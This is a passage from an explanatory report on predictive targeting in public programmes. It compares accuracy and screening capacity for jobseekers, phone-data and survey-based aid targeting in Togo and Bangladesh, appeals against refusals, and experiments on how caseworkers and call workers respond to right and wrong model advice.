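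Junquera and Kern put more weight on calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. In the smaller group, the random forest's predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for logistic regression and 22 for the rule-based score. This advantage looks fragile, because on the full 2022 records the forest was off by 15 points and predicted nearly twice as much long-term unemployment as occurred. The likely reason is that its training data included 2020, when a third of periods without work lasted at least a year, compared with 17 per cent in 2022. A model can still rank people by risk reasonably well after such a change, but a caseworker who told jobseekers their predicted risk would have alarmed many of them unnecessarily.

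### A better model or more caseworkers

An agency with money to improve its predictions could often spend it on helping more people instead. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these two uses of money. In the paper, a planner wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and has enough staff to examine a share α. A model ranks everyone by predicted hardship, and staff examine those ranked highest. The paper measures the system's value by its recall, the share of the worst-off whom staff reach.

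If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, this value depends only on α, β and R²:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here ρ is the square root of R², and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a position on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person is in both the share α with the worst predicted outcomes and the share β with the worst actual outcomes. Dividing Φ₂ by β gives the share of the worst-off who are in both groups.

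The planner then compares two small improvements:

ratio = (gain in V from more screening capacity) / (gain in V from a higher R²)

If the ratio is 3, an agency finds three times as many of the worst-off through a step in capacity as through a step in accuracy, so capacity is the better purchase unless its step costs more than three times as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that for small steps of equal size the ratio is at least 1 under conditions that many programmes meet: R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up 3 to 50 per cent of the population, and there are no more places than worst-off people. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is tiny. Accuracy matters most when an agency has almost no ability to predict or already predicts almost perfectly.

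Suppose an employment office registers 10,000 people a year, of whom 1,500 will be out of work for more than a year. The office can interview 1,000 of the 10,000, and its model has an R² of 0.15. The formula gives the following results.

| Choice | Interviews | R² | Long-term unemployed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1,000 | 0.15 | 351 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 0.20 | 391 |
| More caseworkers | 1,500 | 0.15 | 482 |
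| Simpler model | 1,000 | 0.10 | 307 |

The 500 extra interviews reach 131 more people, about 3.3 times the 40 more reached with the better model. If two additional caseworkers cost €120,000 a year and can do those interviews, the better model is better value only if it costs less than about €36,000 a year. The simpler model reaches 44 fewer people than the current one, but the office could make up the difference with about 180 extra interviews.

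These R² values are realistic. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their theory on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They fitted models to people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then tested them on people who became unemployed in 2015. A gradient boosting model with 80 variables reached an R² of 0.15. If the employment agency had interviewed the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would have reached 28 per cent of the long-term unemployed, somewhat more than the formula predicts. Interviewing the top 25 per cent would have reached 56 per cent of the long-term unemployed. To reach three-quarters, the agency would have had to interview about 40 per cent of all jobseekers, although only about 15 per cent became long-term unemployed.

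They also fitted a decision tree that reaches any answer in at most four questions and fits on a single sheet of paper. Its R² was 5 per cent lower, apparently falling from 0.15 to about 0.10, and it identified between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the long-term unemployed, depending on capacity. That is a real loss for the people it misses, but caseworkers can follow the tree and it costs little to run, so an office could spend the savings on interviews.

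The ratio has to be considered alongside costs, because a percentage point of R² and a percentage point of capacity cannot be compared directly. The calculation also treats a false alarm as harmless, so it does not suit fraud checks.

### When more data are worth buying

In their February 2026 paper *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues extend the comparison to other choices, such as which data to collect and how much money to give each household. They calculate the best result a programme could achieve under each combination of choices, then look for the best combination within a budget.

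They sorted the available variables on German jobseekers into five groups, from basic personal details to long employment histories, and added them one group at a time. Records of a person's past dealings with the employment agency brought most of the improvement in accuracy. They conclude that a simple rule based on past unemployment, which the Catalan rules leave out, would capture nearly all the useful information in the agency's data.

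Their second case is a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, simulated with survey data on 4,694 households. The programme uses a proxy means test, which can rank only households that have answered a short survey. Each survey costs about $13 and each transfer costs $100, so the planner must divide the budget between them. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line of $3 a day as possible, a typical programme that surveys 20 per cent of households and pays 5 per cent already has about the right balance, and it should expand both surveys and transfers as its budget grows.

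The answer changes if the planner cares how poor each household is. Under a standard formula from development economics, with the study's setting, a small transfer does eight times as much good for a household that consumes half as much as another. The planner should then spend much of the first money on surveys, because confusing a poor household with a destitute one now matters. An aid agency that calls its targeting accurate enough has therefore made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing, about how much more the poorest should count.

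### The cost of fairness adjustments

Agencies may also worry that making a model fairer will make it less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested this in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, using four programmes with limited capacity: mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San José, support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for 1,000 American school fundraising projects. They measured fairness by whether people in need had the same chance of being selected whichever group they belonged to (equal recall).

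Before any adjustment, the models' recall in Kansas was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the gap between groups of pupils reached 250 per cent. Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen on earlier data to equalise recall while keeping the total number of places the same. On later cases, these cut-offs reduced the gaps substantially and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

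Such a small loss is plausible because people close to the cut-off can have similar risks. Suppose an agency with 500 places replaces 100 people just above the cut-off with 100 from another group who score just below it, and the newcomers' average risk is 5 percentage points lower. The agency can expect to make five fewer correct selections, which lowers precision by one percentage point. The loss would be larger if risk fell steeply around the cut-off.

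Rodolfa and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, picking the best model for each group and combining the results, but it brought no clear benefit over adjusting a single model. An agency therefore does not always need a more complex model to become fairer, even though Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that complexity can improve a simple rule. But it needs to know each person's group, and some agencies are not allowed to use that information.

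### From predictions to people's lives

A test on past records compares predictions with known outcomes, so it doesn't measure whether using the predictions helps anyone. The person at highest risk is not always the one who would benefit most from help. For example, a training course might lower one jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from 80 to 78 per cent and another's from 50 to 30. Even if a model predicted those risks perfectly, giving a place to the jobseeker at higher risk would do less good than giving it to the other.

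Good predictions may also lead to help that does not work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout had little or no effect on pupils' success. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, using data to advise students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

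Accuracy can also fall when an agency buys a model that the vendor tested on a different population. Liu and colleagues give the example of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the model, it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

Past records also do not show what staff will do with a prediction. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the most suitable employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

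## Choosing aid recipients by phone data, household formula or location

An emergency cash programme may have no caseworker who can ignore a prediction. Software ranks people, and the money goes straight to the phones of those at the top of the list. Shrinking budgets make such automation attractive. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record. Their humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 per cent, to $15.5 billion. These figures are preliminary, but the drop in total aid was steeper than the OECD had projected a year earlier. It expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026 (OECD, 2026).

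OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, estimated in its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) that 239 million people were in need. Agencies planned to help 135 million of them for $33 billion, and gave priority to 87 million, for $23 billion. Even if donors paid for the whole plan, 104 million people in need would be left out, or 152 million if donors paid only for the priority group.

### How Novissi chose recipients

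Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. But its voter registry recorded where people lived and what work they did, so it first paid informal workers in and around the capital, such as vendors, tailors and taxi drivers. About 510,000 people received $20 to $22.50 a month.

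The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first used a wealth map based on satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. In September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 people who appeared to live there and asked about their households and belongings. Measuring consumption by phone was not feasible, so the researchers estimated it with a proxy means test built from an earlier national survey.

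They then obtained the same people's phone records and turned each person's into roughly 1,000 statistics. These covered how often and when the person made calls, how many people they were in touch with, which cell towers they used and how much mobile money they held. The researchers fitted a gradient boosting model to find the patterns that went with low estimated consumption, and used it to score all of the country's roughly 5.8 million subscribers.

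People applied by dialling a code on any basic phone and entering the details of a voter card registered in one of the 100 cantons. The programme paid those with low enough scores by mobile money, without anyone meeting them. It could afford to pay 29 per cent of those who registered.

### What each method missed in Togo

The table shows exclusion errors when each method selects 29 per cent of people and the aim is to reach the poorest 29 per cent. The rural figures come from the 2020 phone survey, and the national figures come from a simulation that used an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019. Prefectures are larger than cantons.

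| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Phone records, spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Ten-question scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
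| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural test, the phone model missed 53 per cent of the poorest people, compared with 61 and 67 per cent for the two geographic options the government had considered. The proxy means test has only a national figure: it missed 37 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the phone model. Togo could not have used the proxy means test in 2020 because it had no register with the household data that the formula needs. The 37 per cent is also a best case, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, whereas formulas in real use become less accurate as they age.

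The national simulation also favors the phone model because it covers only households with an active phone number. In the full survey, households that gave no number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Interviewers using a household formula can find households without a number that a phone model would miss.

The rural figures have a different weakness, because that test defined the "poorest" people as those with the lowest estimates from the proxy means test. Nationally, this formula explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17 per cent there. When the researchers judged the national simulation by proxy means test estimates instead of consumption, every method looked more accurate. The real rural error was therefore probably higher than 53 per cent.

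Simple rules varied in accuracy. Ranking people by what they spent on calls and texts, which anyone could check against a list of their calls, was hardly better than a lottery in the rural test. But paying farm workers first missed slightly fewer poor people nationally than the phone model did. That rule can be stated in one sentence, though identifying farm workers as the poorest group takes good survey data.

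Much of the phone model's predictive power came from location data. With location data alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the rural poverty estimates, compared with 0.41 with all the data. Precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent when the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, which nearly cancelled the gain over geographic targeting.

Poor people could also miss out for reasons other than a score that ruled them out. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up. Of those, 72 per cent succeeded, and the average registration took four attempts. Between 72 and 97 per cent of people who signed up had used their SIM card recently enough to have a score. If these rates were the same for poor people and independent of one another, then out of 100 poor voters, 40 tried to sign up, 29 succeeded, 21 to 28 had a score and 10 to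 13 received money. With a perfect model, only the 21 to 28 who had a score could have received money, and only if there was enough to pay them all.

Aiken and colleagues found that the phone scores did not systematically disadvantage women. The phone requirement probably did, because only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. People could share a phone if each had their own SIM card, but a woman who had to borrow a phone depended on its owner.

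### Phones, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone data, a household formula and selection by neighbours in Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees. The charity GiveDirectly, which had also worked on Novissi's rural phase, was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households there and wanted to reach the poorest 21 per cent. The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households in detail and checked which of the poorest each method would have selected.

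The proxy means test found 52 per cent of them, the phone model 32 per cent, the neighbours 26 per cent and a map of poor areas 24 per cent. A lottery would have found 21 per cent. The gap of 20 percentage points between the proxy means test and the phone model contradicts GiveDirectly's claim, in a summary of the trial, that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods". GiveDirectly concedes later in the same summary that the proxy means test was more accurate.

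The household formula did not need a complex model. Its best version, a regression that drops weak inputs, selected its inputs from 45 facts about each household and found 52 per cent of the poorest. Ordinary regression found 51 per cent, and a random forest only 48. A ten-question scorecard found 42 per cent, far more than the phone model found using 1,578 statistics. As with the German jobseekers, accuracy depended much more on which data the agency had than on how complex its model was.

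### When cheap screening reaches more people

Interviewing every household uses money that could have gone to recipients, so an agency again has to choose between better predictions and more recipients. Suppose it must choose among 100,000 households and gives each recipient $300. A survey costs $13 per household, as in the Ethiopian simulation by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, and scoring phone records costs an invented $1. The results below assume that the share of recipients who are poor stays at the levels found in Bangladesh.

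| Total budget | Method | Spent on screening | Recipients | Poor recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Household formula | $1.3 million | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| $2 million | Phone model | $0.1 million | 6,300 | 2,000 |
| $6 million | Household formula | $1.3 million | 15,700 | 8,100 |
| $6 million | Phone model | $0.1 million | 19,700 | 6,300 |

The two methods break even at a budget of about $32 per household screened. The true figure would probably be lower, because an agency with few places pays only the households ranked poorest, which should favour the more accurate method. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, an evidence summary from the research network J-PAL, associates phone targeting with budgets of around $10 to $50 per household screened. Aiken and colleagues likewise conclude that phone targeting does the most good when the budget is small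 relative to the number of households screened. They estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

These savings are largest if nobody has to visit the households at all. In Bangladesh, interviewers first took a census of about 106,000 households, which gave the researchers phone numbers and GiveDirectly a list of possible recipients. Speed also depends on cooperation from regulators and phone companies. GiveDirectly needed a one-time approval from regulators, and the phone companies, which took part for free, delivered their data later than expected. The census ran in February and March 2023, and the first payments came in November. Togo moved faster, from a phone survey in September 2020 to registrations in November. But its first phase, which used only the voter registry, had started about a month after the country's first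 Covid cases.

### Selection by neighbours and by category

In community selection, people who know the households decide who is poorest. In each of 180 neighbourhoods in Cox's Bazar, between 12 and 25 residents met and agreed on the poorest 20 per cent of households. They could rank only their own neighbours, so residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods selected the same share of households. This probably reduced accuracy only slightly here, since choosing by area did barely better than a lottery.

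The neighbours may also have been judging something other than consumption, since the organisers had asked for the households with the lowest socio-economic status. Neighbours were more likely than the formula or the phone model to choose widows and widowers, even among households with the same consumption. They may know that a widow has nobody to turn to if she falls ill, which a consumption survey does not measure.

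But this explains only part of the poor result. Aiken and colleagues also compared each method with how poor the households felt, and on this measure the meetings did about as well as the phone model and worse than the formula. Opinions that neighbours gave privately had a correlation of 0.32 with actual consumption, against 0.15 for the meetings, so the group discussion may have lost some of what people knew. The researchers saw no evidence that the meetings systematically excluded ethnic minorities or isolated households, a common worry about this method.

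Selecting people by a category such as age or occupation requires only one fact about each person. The error of a categorical scheme depends heavily on its purpose. Togo's government chose informal workers in order to replace wages lost in the lockdown. The same category would have been worse than a lottery for finding the rural poor. Suppose 300 of 1,000 poor households include someone over 65, and a pension reaches all 300. Its exclusion error is 70 per cent if the aim is to help all poor households, but zero if it is to help only those with someone over 65.

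### The case against targeting the poor

Some critics object to all poverty targeting because it always leaves out many of the people it is meant for. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, a proposal for an aid allocation system, cites a review by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, each of which missed at least 44 per cent of its intended recipients. Aiken and colleagues' Bangladesh paper cites an older finding that a quarter of such programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. A universal payment avoids these mistakes and the need to explain refusals.

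However, some of these errors result from a scheme's size, as in WFP's example. An agency with a fixed budget can pay everyone only by paying each person less. The Togo study simulated a budget of $4 million for 154,238 registered people. Equal shares would have been $26 each, while paying only 29 per cent would have given each recipient about $89. Under a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, every targeting method did more good than equal shares, provided the programme paid a suitable number of people. But the formula counts only consumption, so it leaves out any resentment among neighbours who get nothing.

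The critics' argument is therefore stronger for a government that could raise its budget than for an agency distributing a fixed sum after a flood. Universal payments may also win more political support, and so larger budgets, but a comparison at a fixed budget leaves out this effect.

### A refused refugee family

*Proxy Means Test Targeting* (2017), a paper on a proposed national formula for Bangladesh, warns that it would be hard to collect the household data affordably and check them for fraud. Aid agencies have their own tools for assessing refugees, such as the Vulnerability Assessment Framework that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, introduced in Jordan.

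An invented formula shows what an appeal can and cannot correct. Suppose an agency predicts a refugee household's monthly spending per person as

$95 − $7 × (number of members) − $10 (if the head has a disability) + $12 (if an adult finished secondary school)

and pays households whose result is below $60. A family of six with one adult who finished school scores $65, and a text message informs them that they are not eligible. If the agency's records omit the father's disability, correcting them lowers the result to $55 and the family qualifies. But the family will only think to report it if they know that disability counts. Field staff cannot tell them if they too see only the word "ineligible". An agency may even hide the weights from its own staff, so that nobody can coach applicants on what to conceal.

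If a family's records are correct but it has just spent its savings on an operation, corrections will not help, because the formula has no term for medical bills. In Togo's national simulation, the researchers treated the survey answers used in the formula as accurate, so correcting entries would not have helped any of the 37 per cent the formula missed. Only a person with the power to override the formula could have helped them. An agency that allows appeals only against wrong entries therefore leaves most of a good formula's errors in place.

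The share of appeals that succeed can also mislead. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 families, 1,000 of them appeal and 400 win. The agency can report that 40 per cent of appeals succeed, even though appeals have corrected only 4 per cent of its wrongful refusals.

### Who can explain a refusal, and who can correct it

The error figures below are from Cox's Bazar. The entries on explanation and correction are inferred from how each method works, not from data on appeals.

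| Method | Exclusion error | Needed before the first payment | Who can explain a refusal | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 68% | A sample survey, phone records and a fitted model | Data scientists, and only roughly | Staff with another way to assess the person |
| Household formula | 48% | An interview with each household, or a recent register | Staff who know the weights | Staff, for wrong entries; a person with override power for the rest |
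| Location | 76% | A poverty map | Anyone | Staff, for a wrong address; the government, for the choice of areas |
| Community meeting | 74% | A meeting in each neighbourhood | The people who attended | The same people, or an outside complaints body |
| Category, such as age | Not tested | A register or identity papers | Anyone | Whoever keeps the register |

Choosing aid recipients by location makes refusals easy to understand, but it can still wrongly exclude three-quarters of the poorest people. Understanding the rule does not help a destitute family in a better-off village, because their address is correct and the rule has no exceptions. Age is easier to prove, though a displaced person may have lost her birth certificate.

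Individual decisions are hardest to review under the phone model. If it wrongly refuses a woman, her call records are probably accurate, so she has no false entry to correct. The model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and a call centre worker cannot see why. Someone would have to assess her in another way, for example with the ten-question scorecard. GiveDirectly suggests something similar for disasters, with phone data used to make a quick list of likely recipients and field teams sent to check it and add people. This could also include people without phones, but the phone data would save less money as the teams visited more households.

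Nowak proposes a stricter division of work, in which software may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone. His model, AllotNet, is meant to learn from a study in six languages that asks participants to allocate scarce aid in 27 dilemmas. It would then rank households by seven criteria, with weights that staff can read and change. Nowak has not yet trained it on real data. He tested it on 5.6 million simulated sessions with preferences he had specified in advance, and it recovered those preferences. This is a useful check of the software, but it does not test what real people think is fair or whether the ranking would find more hungry families.

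The model is small and readable, but the public version of the paper does not name its seven criteria. Nowak is withholding them until 2030 so that they do not influence future participants. For now, outsiders cannot judge which characteristics would lead to a higher rank.

The ban on automatic rejection would also protect people less when money is short. If a programme can pay 10,000 families and 50,000 are in the queue, staff who start at the top may never open most of the files. The families at the bottom would receive no refusal, so they would have no decision to appeal.

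## Experiments on people who check a model's advice

If software is not allowed to reject anyone, as Nowak proposes for AllotNet, families depend on staff noticing when it has ranked them too low. Rudin expects staff to notice more errors if they can read the model, because they can see which facts it leaves out. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and measuring how often they correct it. People usually did badly in these experiments, but studies of two American child protection agencies are more encouraging.

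### A visible formula for apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a regression model. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

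In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than a comparison group without one, but less accurate on average than if they had copied the model's predictions.

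The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model came closest to the true price, and people who could see the weights did worst. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

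In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew that they would see a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could then calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input formula as for the hidden eight-input one. But people who saw a formula corrected its large mistakes better than those in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and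 colleagues suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment.

A readable formula therefore helped people predict its results, which is useful to an adviser who has to tell a family whether to apply. It did not help people notice when a result was wrong. A benefits agency could adopt two remedies from the later experiments. It could ask officials to record their own view before they see a score, and it could flag unusual households for attention. Both take time, and the second works only for kinds of household the agency already knows to be unusual.

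The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy. The hidden models were also linear regressions, with almost the same accuracy as the visible ones, so the experiments tested the effect of showing people a formula. They did not compare a simple model with one too complex to read.

### Too much trust and too little

The participants changed good predictions too much and bad ones too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on both tendencies. Automation bias can make people miss a problem that the system has not flagged, or act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop relying on a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

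Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle check the answer, such as flying and medical diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasts, where nobody can yet know the answer. Benefits offices do both kinds of task, such as checking payslips and predicting long-term unemployment. People are more likely to rely too much on a system when the task is complex or they are short of time, and less likely to when they have to justify their decisions.

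People can also be selective about which advice they accept. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Another study found that judges in Maryland tended to follow sentencing recommendations for violent offences when an error made them too lenient, but to discount them when an error made them too harsh. To detect both patterns, an agency would need to record whose results staff change and in which direction, as well as the total number of overrides.

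### Right and wrong advice to caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how written advice from a language model affects caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, but do not decide claims. A wrong answer from them can still do harm, because someone told that she does not qualify may never apply.

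Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on errors that auditors had found in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, received no advice. The other 94 saw a suggestion with each question. The suggestions looked like a chatbot's replies, but the researchers had prepared them in advance so they could set the share of correct suggestions at ten levels, from 53 to 100 per cent.

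Caseworkers without advice answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. The average was 57 per cent with advice that was 53 to 73 per cent accurate, 73 per cent with advice that was 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent with advice that was at least 96 per cent accurate. Even poor advice therefore helped on average, but improving its accuracy beyond 93 per cent added little. Caseworkers with the best advice would have scored at least 96 per cent if they had copied it.

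The averages conceal the effect of wrong suggestions. To measure it, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column of the table is calculated from their results. It shows how often advice must be right before it does more good than harm, which is

(accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice) / (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

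| Questions | Without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice | Advice helps if it is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% of the time |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% of the time |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% of the time |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% of the time |

On easy questions, wrong advice can hurt caseworkers' performance much more than right advice can improve it. The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four such questions, but they suggest that a chatbot has to be very reliable before it helps staff with rules they already know. An agency might therefore want to limit its chatbot to hard questions, but even experts had trouble identifying these. Only about half of the questions that the experts had labelled hard were hard for caseworkers without advice.

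The calculation assumes that caseworkers treat a suggestion the same way whether the chatbot is generally good or bad, and the experiment supports this. Caseworkers reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their tendency to agree did not depend significantly on the quality of the advice. Their estimates of the advice's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Warning them to be more sceptical might help them avoid some wrong suggestions, but could also lead them to reject more right ones.

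Gosciak and colleagues recommend testing whether quotations from the official rules would help, since staff could then check the answer themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides some support from another field, court rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an assistant that cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without the assistant. But citations take time to check, and 37 per cent of the caseworkers in Los Angeles failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully.

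The experiment was inspired by a real chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. This chatbot answered 85 per cent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a sample of 89 questions, it was also right 85 per cent of the time when it could choose from multiple-choice answers, but only 76 per cent of the time when it had to write the answer itself, as it would when caseworkers use it.

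Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of an evaluation of the chatbot, gives an average improvement in accuracy of 40 per cent. This appears to refer to the same experiment, in which accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, from 49 to 70 per cent. More than half of the caseworkers who received advice saw suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate, so the improvement is probably larger than Nava's chatbot would achieve. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers could use the chatbot in their work, and their use of it tended to decline. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, emphasise the benefits for newer staff, but two of the six authors work for Nava.

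Chatbots that search or summarise files create a different problem, because a caseworker can check the notes they select but must read the rest of the file to find any they missed. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on the records of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help trace themes through a family's case, but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the agency's goals for the family, especially in complex cases.

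### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally created a test of how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at its child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to predict whether authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. The worker sees a score from 1 to 20 for the child at highest risk. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

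A technical fault gave the model wrong inputs, including zeros where the records contained other values. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. They left out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and to about 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have been mandatory investigations were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

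Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that it marked by mistake. Except at the highest scores, workers treated cases with inflated scores much like other cases with the same displayed score.

Workers had not ignored the tool. Among cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share that workers investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards. But they could also listen to the allegation and open the county's data system, where the family's history was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who read the history could reach the right decision without realising that the score was wrong.

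This may be why the workers limited the damage but apparently did not discover the fault. The tool did not show its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the inputs might have found the fault, but might also have trusted them and stopped checking the original records. Case-level oversight protected many children from the faulty scores, but finding the fault still required system-level oversight, such as automatically comparing the model's inputs with the county's records.

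### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday to decide which reported families to investigate, and sent investigators to about 30 per cent of them. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families, and discussed the rest, the control group, without one. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

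The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The chance of removal was less than 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. The developers chose a form of logistic regression that drops weak inputs over more complex methods because it ran faster. The model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Workers knew what kinds of information went into the score and could look up nearly all of it, but they saw no explanation of why a particular child scored high or low.

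Teams read the allegation aloud before one member checked the tool's score. They were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure what happened to the children afterwards. Their main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, or by 21 per cent (p = 0.068, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent). The share of children with the highest levels of harm fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent. This result is much clearer statistically, but Grimon and Mills had not planned to test it in advance.

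They found no significant change in how often children returned to the agency's attention or were removed from their homes, although the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals. Grimon and Mills cite a similar trial in another agency, but it was also too small to measure effects on children's welfare.

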